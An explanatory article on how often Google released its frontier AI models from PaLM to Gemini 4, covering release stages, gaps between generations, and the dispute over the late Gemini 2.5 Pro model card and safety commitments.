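# How fast Google released its frontier AI models, from PaLM and Bard to Gemini 2.5

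## Why did Google start out behind, and what did it change?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini family of large language models. These are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. Gemini models also learn from images, audio and video. Google released the first of them in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on several comparisons of AI models.

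People who tell this story usually claim that Google's release cadence sped up and that Google went from trailing the frontier to setting it. Release cadence is how often a developer puts out new models, measured by the time between releases. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has shown at a given date. Unreleased models don't count, which matters because Google's trouble in 2022 had more to do with releasing models than with building them.

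A generation is a numbered family of Gemini models, such as 1.5 or 2.5, that come in several sizes. The flagship is the largest and most capable model of a generation, which Google called Ultra in Gemini 1.0 and Pro from 1.5 to 3.1. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. Google releases models at different stages of readiness. An experimental release is open to the public for testing, with low usage limits and no promise that Google will keep it. A preview is open to developers, usually for a fee, but Google may still change or withdraw it at short notice. General availability, also called a stable release, means Google calls the model fit for production use, in products other people depend on.

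### PaLM: a paper in 2022, a service in 2023

On 4 April 2022 Google announced a language model called PaLM. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) described a system with 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Google trained it on 6,144 of its own chips. PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. It solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with eight worked examples in its prompt. The previous best was 55%, by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had been trained further on 7,500 practice problems and given a calculator.

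Nobody reading that in the spring of 2022 would have concluded that Google was behind. The results count for slightly less because Google ran the tests itself, and four of the six earlier models it named in the 29-test comparison came from Google or its sister company DeepMind. But PaLM also beat GPT-3, which was part of the same comparison.

Narang and Chowdhery pointed readers to a paper, a model card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) and some sample outputs, including PaLM's explanation of a joke about a whale, but they offered outsiders no way to try the model.

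Some developers first got access on 14 March 2023, 344 days after Google announced PaLM. Google opened an API, an interface through which other people's software can send requests to a model, to "select developers" in a private preview (Huffman and Woodward, 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*). It offered one "efficient" model, with other sizes to follow. Google Cloud also limited its new tools for building on Google's models to trusted testers (Kurian, 2023, *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace*). A public preview for developers in the United States followed on 11 May, 402 days after PaLM's announcement (James and Tokumine, 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite moving into public preview*). By then the API ran on PaLM's successor, so a developer without an invitation could not have used the 2022 model through it.

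Google had treated an earlier model the same way. It unveiled LaMDA, a model for conversation, in 2021 and let the public use it only in restricted trials. Fortune (2023) reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant built by Google researchers and found it of little use. OpenAI released its own imperfect chatbot to everyone, while Google was more selective about who could try its experiments.

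### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nearly eight months after the PaLM announcement. The embarrassing part for Google was that its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals rest. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", according to Grant and Metz of *The New York Times*, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording from inside the company. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent Alphabet, upended the work of numerous groups. Staff from research, from Trust and Safety and from other departments moved over to building and releasing AI products, with a conference in May as the horizon. (Pichai later denied having issued the alert himself.)

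Google's leaders said they had not released a chatbot first because of concerns about its quality. At a staff meeting after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai and Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told employees that the company's chatbot had similar abilities, but that they had decided to wait because such a system might spread false information. Three years later, Pichai again cited quality, saying of the unreleased chatbot, "It still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*).

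Grant and Metz also raised a less flattering possible motive, which was protecting Google's advertising business. Ads brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on one. The argument makes sense, but they based it on their own analysis and on outsiders such as Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee whose startup was building similar technology, and did not attribute it to the memo. Google could have had both motives. The quality problem was real, as Google inadvertently showed a few weeks later.

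On 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft was due to show a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, Pichai (2023) announced a chatbot named Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard went first to a group of trusted testers and ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, because a much smaller model needs less computing power and can serve more people. The cost of running a very large model for millions of users was probably another reason Google had kept PaLM to itself, though Pichai did not make that connection.

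The announcement included a short promotional clip in which a user asked Bard how to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A ground-based telescope in Chile had done that in 2004, seventeen years before the Webb launched. Reuters reported the mistake shortly before a Google event in Paris about Bard, and on 8 February Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, recorded a fall of nearly 8% in the share price. The market values Bove gives, $1.35 trillion the week before and $1.27 trillion on the day, imply a loss of $80 billion rather than the $100 billion in the title.

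Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, but only by sign-up in the United States and the United Kingdom. It still ran on the lightweight version of LaMDA. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* called the chatbot an experiment and gave a new example of its mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Google's executives had gone ahead with the launch despite a negative risk assessment from the company's own AI ethics team. There is little evidence that the underlying problem had gone away since November, and Google seems instead to have become more willing to tolerate it.

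PaLM 2 came seven weeks later, on 10 May 2023, at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. This time Google had products ready. Its *Introducing PaLM 2* announced more than 25 products and features that used the model, and promised four sizes, from Gecko, small enough for a phone, through Otter and Bison to Unicorn. Bard switched to PaLM 2 and expanded to 180 countries. The public preview for American developers opened the next day. Google was still holding back Unicorn, the largest model. When the programmer Willison (2023) read the documentation on 12 May, he found only Bison and Gecko on offer, with Bison described as the "most capable".

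The Decoder reported that, at the same conference, Google confirmed it was already working on Gemini, a multimodal model (one that handles images and sound as well as text).

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Gemini needed people and chips from two organisations that had been running separate projects. Google Brain was a California-based team inside Google Research. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014 for roughly $500 million. Both sides had trained large language models, LaMDA and PaLM at Google Research and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. They had also "developed an internal rivalry", according to The Next Web.

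Dean described this problem in a later interview with the podcast Latent Space. The Brain team had a language-model effort, while other parts of Brain and Google Research had separate multimodal efforts. DeepMind had Chinchilla for language and Flamingo for images with text. All of them shared Google's chips and a limited supply of very good researchers. Dean wrote a one-page memo that, as he recalled, said "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposed one effort to train a single model that would be multimodal from the start. He also picked the name Gemini, which is Latin for twins.

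The podcast's host put a related explanation to Dean. A former OpenAI executive who later worked at Google had said that OpenAI was willing to stake everything on one project, whereas everybody at Google had a quota of computing power. Dean said he would "somewhat agree". If a model gets better largely because more computation goes into a single training run, dividing the chips among many teams tends to produce several middling models and no outstanding one.

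In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a 2026 conversation, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led research at DeepMind, said AI research had once been closer to academic exploration, and how a team was organised was not key. He said very large models turned it into a focused operation, with many researchers working on one problem. Dean also mentioned the eight-hour time difference between London and California as an obstacle.

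Having two teams with two sets of models may explain why Google had nothing better than PaLM by 2023, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside the company could use PaLM in 2022. Google built PaLM while the teams were still separate, using the largest set of its chips that anyone had used for training up to then, and still kept it from the public for most of a year.

Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called it the latest move "to keep from falling behind in the AI race". The new unit, Google DeepMind, pooled the researchers of both groups and backed them with Google's computing resources. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would be its chief executive and that Dean would become Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. Dean would lead the most important technical projects, starting with a series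 of powerful multimodal models. The rest of Google Research stayed separate under James Manyika. Hassabis (2023) told his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the reasons for the merger were greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making.

Pichai thought the merger worked. A year later, in Google's *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that bringing the teams together had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". That is plausible, but everyone who has described the merger from the inside had a hand in it, and Dean is describing the success of his own memo. Joint work also seems to have begun before the merger was announced. Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders, places the start of the project in early 2023, and Hassabis mentioned in April that the leaders had been coordinating "over recent months". PaLM 2 appeared only 20 days after the merger, too soon for the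 new unit to deserve much credit for it. The first model that one can fairly call a joint product is Gemini 1.0, which did not appear until December.

Google's AI leadership has since changed. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, and Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

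### Gemini 1.0, in stages

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, in three sizes. Nano, the smallest, ran on the Pixel 8 Pro phone. Pro, the middle size, went into Bard that day, and developers could build on it from 13 December through Google's AI Studio and Vertex AI services. Google based its claim to have beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on Ultra, its flagship, but the public could not use that model yet. Google said Ultra needed extensive safety testing first, and promised to share the results with the United States government under an executive order President Biden had signed that October.

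Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024 as part of a paid subscription. It renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini the same day.

The public waited 64 days for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model, a big change from 2022, when Google did not offer PaLM to the public at all. Gemini 1.0 has at least three defensible release dates, including 6 December, when Google published Ultra's scores, and 8 February, when customers could first check them. Using the December date makes Google look faster.

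Gemini 1.5 followed a week after Ultra. Google then released 2.0, 2.5, 3, 3.1 and 3.5, followed by Flash-only updates from 3.6 to 3.8, and Gemini 4 in autumn 2026.

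## Did the time between releases get shorter?

Google released far more models in the year to June 2025 than in the year before, but new generations did not arrive at a steadily faster rate. The wait for a new flagship that Google called finished got longer.

The table below runs from PaLM to Gemini 4. Most of its Gemini dates come from Google's release log for developers (Google, 2026) and, for autumn 2026, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

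| Generation | Announced | Days since the row above | Open to developers without an invitation | Flagship generally available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | – | never | – |
| PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | 401 | 11 May 2023 (US only) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 210 | 13 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 (subscribers) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 15 February 2024 | 71 | 9 April 2024 | 23 May 2024 |
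| Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 300 | 11 December 2024 | never |
| Gemini 2.5 | 25 March 2025 | 104 | 25 March 2025 | 17 June 2025 |
| Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025 | 238 | 18 November 2025 | never |
| Gemini 3.1 | 19 February 2026 | 93 | 19 February 2026 | still a preview in mid-November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19 May 2026 | 89 | 19 May 2026 | no flagship released |
| Gemini 4 | 30 September 2026 | 134 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 |

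Gemini 1.5 could take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for several long novels. It also used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process any given input. Gemini 2.0 could produce images and speech as well as text, and could use tools such as Google Search while it answered. Google's *Listen to a deep dive conversation about Gemini 2.0* (2024) also dates it to 11 December. Reasoning became standard with Gemini 2.5, meaning that the models were trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Google calls this "thinking", and Kavukcuoglu, in *Gemini 2.5*, described all the 2.5 models as thinking models.

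### Gaps between generations

The gaps in the third column go up and down. They fell from 300 days to 104 in March 2025, which would have looked like a dramatic speed-up at the time, and then rose to 238 days.

The last few releases look fast only if Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 are listed separately. If they are counted as updates to Gemini 3, then 316 days passed between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, the longest gap since PaLM 2. But the table lists 1.5 and 2.5 separately, so it would be odd to leave out 3.5. Gemini 3.5 appeared only in the smaller Flash sizes, but 2.0 also started out as a Flash model.

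If only the whole-numbered versions are counted, the gap shrinks every time. Gemini 2.0 came 371 days after 1.0, Gemini 3 came 342 days after 2.0, and Gemini 4 came 316 days after 3. Each interval is about four weeks shorter than the one before, a gradual trend based on only three intervals. It also depends on how Google numbers its models, and Google could have called 1.5 "Gemini 2". The last interval slightly overstates the trend, because it ends on 30 September, when only a small group of security partners could use Gemini 4. The general release came 329 days after Gemini 3.

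As with Gemini 1.0, the intervals depend on which dates are used. Google announced 1.5 Flash at its conference on 14 May 2024, but its log lists the preview as starting on 10 May. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, as a paid preview on 4 April and as a stable model on 17 June, 84 days after the experimental release. The interval from the stable 1.5 Pro to the experimental 2.5 Pro is 306 days, but the interval between the two stable releases is 390 days. The choice of date also explains some of the apparent speed of Gemini 1.5's release. Google announced it 71 days after 1.0, but developers without an invitation got it 118 days after they got 1.0.

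### Gaps between flagships

Flagship releases slowed down for businesses that wait for general availability. Stable versions of 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro were 390 days apart, and the next stable flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, came 483 days after 2.5 Pro. Google never took 2.0 Pro beyond an experimental release. It shut down 3 Pro, still a preview, in March 2026, and Google Cloud still listed 3.1 Pro under a preview name on 16 November.

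Google released a revised stable version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, which splits the 390-day gap into gaps of 124 and 266 days but does not shorten the 483-day gap.

If previews and experimental releases count, the gaps between flagships from Ultra in February 2024 to Argon in October 2026 are 61, 302, 48, 238, 93 and 236 days. Google seems to have released flagships in pairs, with a short gap within each pair and a long wait before the next release. The long waits fell from 302 days to 238, then barely changed at 236.

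### Counting every model

The strongest evidence for a faster pace comes from counting models of every size. The next table counts each newly named version of a general-purpose Gemini model, and leaves out models specialised for areas such as images, video, speech and robotics. The counts use Google's log up to early September 2026, and after that Google Cloud's notes and the copy of the log in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

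| Period | Experimental or preview | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| July–December 2024 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| January–June 2025 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| January–June 2026 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| July–3 December 2026 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Google's releases abruptly became more frequent in August 2024, when it released four experimental versions, as many models as in the previous half-year. In the eleven months from August through June 2025, it released 26. Nineteen of those were experimental or preview versions, and five of the 14 released in early 2025 were successive versions of 2.5 Pro, so the count mostly reflects how often Google released work in progress.

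At Google's developer conference on 20 May 2025, Pichai (2025) said in *Google I/O 2025* that the company was "shipping faster than ever". By this count he was right, but the pace was near its peak, and the number of releases fell by almost two thirds over the next six months.

### Why Google could release models faster

Two Google DeepMind product managers explained the faster pace in Stack Overflow's podcast interview *Better vibes and vibe coding with Gemini 2.5* (June 2025). Tulsee Doshi, who led the product team for the Gemini models, divided model development into stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of data, which produces a base model. Post-training adjusts the base model, partly by fine-tuning it on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. After training, developers can still get better results during inference,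 when the model answers a user, by letting it think for longer.

Doshi said Google could respond to a complaint at whichever stage was most suitable, and so release improved versions "at a quicker pace". Pre-training is the slow and expensive stage. Ben Popper, one of the hosts, had described it as a long commitment costing tens and eventually hundreds of millions of dollars, not something a company would go back to while deciding on the final version of a model. Google probably could not have made 26 releases in eleven months if each had needed its own pre-training run. Doshi said Google had also begun to pre-train models so that they would respond better to changes in post-training.

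The later models fit this account, with entirely new models still taking most of a year and revisions coming quickly in between. Gemini 3 Pro was not based on an earlier model. Google based 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro on it, 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash, and 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash each on the one before. The next entirely new model was Gemini 4 Argon.

Reasoning gave Google another way to improve a model without starting again. It released an experimental thinking version of 2.0 Flash on 19 December 2024, eight days after 2.0 Flash itself, and a revised one 33 days later. But reasoning training has its own bottleneck. Doshi called high-quality data for reinforcement learning critical, and Logan Kilpatrick, the other product manager, said it is scarce because people hand over finished reports but seldom write down the thinking behind them.

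Kilpatrick put more weight on infrastructure. He said that a year or two earlier, AI developers had lacked the computing power and the systems to build and deploy new models quickly. But he was talking about the whole industry, so this can't explain why Google in particular sped up. Unlike most of its rivals, Google has its own line of AI chips, called TPUs. Pichai credited Google's infrastructure with the models' progress and described the newest TPU, Ironwood, as ten times as powerful as the previous generation. Infrastructure is plausible as a general explanation, but Ironwood is weak evidence for it, because Google designed the chip especially for running reasoning models and Pichai gave no figures for how much faster Google could train them.

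Part of the change came from Google's decision to stop holding models back for its yearly conference. Pichai said Google would once have saved its best models for the event, but was now just as likely to release one on "a Tuesday in March", as it had done with 2.5 Pro. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, an analysis of 67 releases by seven AI developers, points out that a company can make this change only once. Any further speed-up has to come from something else, such as faster training runs.

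Kilpatrick said that Google was not releasing so many early versions just to put out "more stuff", and that developers should hold it to the goal of getting better models into production faster. Google met that goal at first for Flash. The stable version of 2.0 Flash came 258 days after that of 1.5 Flash, and the stable 2.5 Flash followed 132 days later. The 390-day gap between stable versions of Pro suggests that Google did not meet the goal there.

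### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

In 2026 the Pro and Flash lines no longer followed the same release schedule. Google released 3.1 Pro as a preview in February and 3.5 Flash as a stable model on 19 May. That month Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June. Most people expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out.

Google instead released Gemini 3.6 Flash after 63 days, 3.7 Flash after another 23, and 3.8 Flash after another 20. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) contrasts these releases with the absence of the flagship and collects several explanations for it. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. If so, Google's quick progress with the small models was making the large one harder to justify. The *Journal*'s sources also said that changes to Flash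 need less computing power, so several research teams can try different approaches in parallel, whereas each change to Pro uses more of the available computing power.

Google also had commercial reasons to favour Flash. Its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and the company acknowledged that it was short of computing power. A model that needs less computing power makes better use of scarce chips. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, cited another reason, which Axios had reported in July, that morale was poor among Google DeepMind's employees. It is hard to say how much morale mattered, but Google has acknowledged the shortage of computing power, which would explain both the fast Flash releases and the slow release of Pro.

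In its announcement of 3.8 Flash, Google emphasized self-improvement, crediting long-running loops of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". This went further than its earlier statements, which described a similar loop of two agents building and playing a game in May and one of three agents helping to train a robotics model in August. The 20-day gap between 3.7 and 3.8 is consistent with this claim, but it is equally consistent with small models being easier to change. Shao noted that the method may work better on Flash than on Pro.

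Google then began releasing its top models faster too. It unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and made it generally available on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon went to selected users on 28 October and to everyone on 10 November, followed by Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google had released no new flagship over the summer, then introduced four models in seven weeks. But Carbon builds on Argon, and Google adapted Hydrogen and Neon from Carbon, so only the first of the four was a new model.

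Google deprecated Argon on 1 December, according to Releasebot, and will redirect all requests for it to Carbon from 15 December, 63 days after Argon became generally available. By comparison, developers could use the stable version of 2.5 Pro for 532 days before Google began to redirect their requests.

### Were only Anthropic and OpenAI speeding up?

On 19 June 2026, with 3.5 Pro still expected any day, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, posted that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, the developers that have such AI should be releasing models and products more and more often (Mollick, 2026). He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at any other company, including those that had seemed to be catching up the year before. He did not name Google in the post, but it is the obvious candidate for one of those companies. In *The twilight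 of the chatbots*, an issue of his newsletter One Useful Thing, he remarked that Google had not released a new model for a while.

A day later, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting distinct frontier models and major new versions released since the start of 2023, leaving out minor updates. Anthropic had 13, OpenAI 11 and Google 8. In the latest four quarters, they had 6, 5 and 4. SwiftAlerts concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating and that Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not.

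For Google, these numbers don't support the conclusion. If four of its eight releases came in the last year, the other four came in the two and a half years before it, so its rate rose two and a half times, from 1.6 releases a year to four. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates slightly more than doubled. With so few releases, one more or less would change the ranking, and SwiftAlerts admitted that reasonable people would count different ones. It also described Google as nearly flat through 2025 and sprinting in the second quarter of 2026, but Google's log looks quite different. Google released Gemini 2.5 and 3 in 2025, and its only new general-purpose models in the second quarter of 2026 were 3.5 Flash and the stable version of 3.1 Flash-Lite.

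Segreto's count is better evidence for Mollick's claim, because it measures the days between each company's releases. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods, while Google's average gap grew in 2026. The half-year totals above also show Google slowing down, with fewer Gemini models in early 2026 than in any half-year since early 2024. So Mollick described Google's position in June fairly accurately.

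His explanation is much harder to check. SwiftAlerts conceded that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve as self-improving AI. Google's burst of releases in 2024 and 2025 is a good example, since a change of release policy and more work on post-training explain much of it. The description of Google also went out of date quickly. Segreto's count stops on 16 July 2026, and Google released two models five days later and six more by 18 November.

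## What do "experimental" and "preview" releases change?

Most of the models Google released in its busiest stretch were experimental or preview versions. Google uses these labels to show developers how far they can rely on a model. The labels are a much weaker guide to how many people can use it, and in the spring of 2025 this led to a dispute over whether Google had broken its promises on AI safety.

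### What each stage allows

Google published rules for experimental models in November 2024, and by mid-2026 it had also defined preview and stable models in its documentation. The table combines those rules with what Google has done in practice.

| | Experimental | Preview | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Everyone | Any developer, usually with a billing account | Any developer |
| Price | Free in the case of 2.5 Pro | Usually paid | Usually paid |
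| Usage limits | Low | Sometimes lower than for stable models | Standard |
| How long Google keeps it | No promise | Until Google gives at least two weeks' notice | Often a year or more before 2026 |
| Can the name lead to another model? | Yes, without notice | Yes | Usually not, but Google has done it |

Developers specify a model by name in their code, so Google can change which model a name refers to without developers changing their code. Some names exist for this purpose, such as "gemini-pro-latest", which refers to the newest Pro model, whatever its release stage. On 21 January 2026 Google pointed that name to the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and it withdrew that preview 47 days later.

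In the 2024 rules, Google wrote that it released experimental models to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly, and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last reason makes release counts a less reliable measure of Google's pace, because Google released some models partly to look fast. It is also in tension with Kilpatrick's later assurance that Google was not just trying to release "more stuff". By mid-2026 Google had dropped that reason from its documentation and kept the other two.

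### From experimental to stable

The experimental stage seems to have worked as intended in the late summer of 2024. Google released an experimental version of 1.5 Pro on 1 August and another on 27 August, along with experimental versions of 1.5 Flash and a smaller model, 1.5 Flash-8B. Revised stable versions of 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash followed 28 days later. Flash-8B went through one more experimental version and became stable on 3 October.

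The two experimental models of November 2024 are harder to classify. Google named them gemini-exp-1114 and gemini-exp-1121, after their release dates, and gave them no generation number. Its documentation for the first listed only "quality improvements". They count as two releases in a week, but building a product on either would have been unwise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro went through every stage, as Google's release log shows:

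| Date in 2025 | Stage | Days since first release | What happened to that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Experimental | 0 | Google shut it down on 26 June |
| 4 April | Preview | 10 | Its name led to the May version from 6 May |
| 6 May | Preview | 42 | Its name led to the stable version from 26 June |
| 5 June | Preview | 72 | Google scheduled its shutdown for 2 December |
| 17 June | Stable | 84 | Google limited it to existing users on 18 September 2026 |

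The first two rows describe the same model. In a footnote to a later edition of the model card, Google DeepMind said that the model it had called "Preview" would now be called "Experimental (03-25)". On 4 April, Google changed the price and the limits. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* offered paying developers higher limits and kept the experimental version free with lower ones.

The May version was better at writing code and at function calling, which means requesting actions from other software. Developers who requested the March preview by its dated name got the May version from the day it came out, and Google's log contains no earlier warning of the switch. 9to5Google (2025) noted that the Gemini app gave users no sign of the update. Google relabelled the 2.5 models in the app from "experimental" to "preview" that week, and told the site that only the names had changed.

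Google took 84 days to get 2.5 Pro from its first release to a stable version, compared with 98 for 1.5 Pro and 56 for 2.0 Flash. The 98 days count from the announcement of 1.5 Pro, though, and developers without an invitation couldn't use it for the first 54. It became stable 44 days later, so the public used unfinished versions of 2.5 Pro for almost twice as long. The 56 days also slightly understate how long 2.0 Flash took to finish, because Google had listed images and speech among the experimental version's outputs, but the stable version produced only text.

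Some models never got a stable release. Google released 2.0 Pro as an experimental model on 5 February 2025, superseded it with 2.5 Pro 48 days later, and scheduled its shutdown for December. Google also retired the experimental thinking versions of 2.0 Flash without a stable release.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025 and never made a stable version. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model, and it did so on 9 March, 111 days after the release. Users had 11 days' notice, less than the two weeks that Google promised in its documentation a few months later. Users of the stable 2.0 Flash had 103 days. Google then redirected requests for 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, which was also a preview, so a business that wanted a stable Pro model had to go back to 2.5. A count of stable releases would leave out 3 Pro, though it was Google's flagship for three months.

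### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page card 22 days later, on 16 April. Until then, people were using what was arguably the world's most capable model without any published information about its safety tests.

Google had promised to publish such information in voluntary commitments that it and several other companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". A model was in scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness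 for deployment". Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave.

Google and 15 other organisations made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and the uses a model is or isn't suited to. In paragraph VII they agreed to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. In paragraph VIII they agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks.

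Within days, Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the release of 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Google had described the model as state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks, which put it in scope, but the announcement did not mention safety. Without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. The newsletter considered this especially worrying because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models might soon be able to help people build biological weapons, and 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models.

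In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, blamed the race between companies. He said that if companies could not keep even their most basic voluntary promises, they were "clearly releasing models too quickly". When the model card appeared, he called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests before the release or now held back the results until all its users had the model.

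A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had completed its pre-release testing before the model came out on 25 March. If so, Google had results at release and either chose not to publish them or had not written them up.

Other companies also published little safety information or published it late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the tool's safety document, and in April it declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Google could not easily make the same argument about a model it was advertising as the best in the world.

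### Does the "experimental" label excuse Google?

Google instead pointed to the model's release stage. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no card because the company considered the model an experimental release. After the card came out, a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said Google would publish a more detailed report "once per model family", with the final version.

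This is a weak defence against the White House wording. The commitment covers "public releases" and makes no exception for unfinished models, and Google's rules opened experimental models to all users. There seems to be no public count of how many people used 2.5 Pro in those three weeks. The label limited how much each person could use the model but not how many people could use it, and a limit on each person's use would not stop anyone from asking a dangerous question.

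The defence also stopped applying almost at once. On 4 April, the day after the TechCrunch report, Google began selling access to the same model as a preview, but it didn't publish the card until 12 days later. PauseAI's timeline puts the preview on 16 April, the same day as the card, so it leaves out this delay, which is one of the better arguments against Google.

Google has a stronger defense on timing, since neither set of commitments gives a deadline. But when Pichai boasted about "a Tuesday in March", he treated 25 March as the real release date. If it was, Google published the card's safety information three weeks after release. If the real release was the stable version in June, the card came out two months before it, but Google also went 390 days between stable flagships. Google can't reasonably use the March date to measure its speed and the June date to judge whether its safety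 reports were on time.

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments is the biggest problem for Google. The words "if at all" make it very easy to meet, because a company can comply by saying that no outsider tested its model. In April, Google would not tell Nolan and Kahn whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had examined 2.5 Pro. The first card did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of unnamed outside testers, and PauseAI found no names in the longer reports Google published by the end of June.

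In July, the British minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question about Google's compliance. Clark said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", but did not say whether Google had (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

On 29 August 2025 a group of British politicians took up the complaint in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Of the 63 signatories, 14 were members of the House of Commons, and the rest were members of the House of Lords, including two bishops, or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They rejected the "experimental" defence, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment that way, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they had tested it.

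Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said Gemini 2.5 had undergone safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the security institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also told *TIME* that it had given the institute the model only after the March release, and named three other outside testers. The late testing did not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which require companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". But Google took five months to explain who had been involved, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph VIII.

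### Later model cards and the first release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google published model cards sooner after that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated November 2025. The model came out on 18 November, so the card appeared at most 12 days after the model and may well have appeared the same day. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out at most nine days after its model. Both models were previews, so by then Google was documenting models that it still considered unfinished. Google DeepMind also wrote a separate report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, including the risk that it could help someone cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

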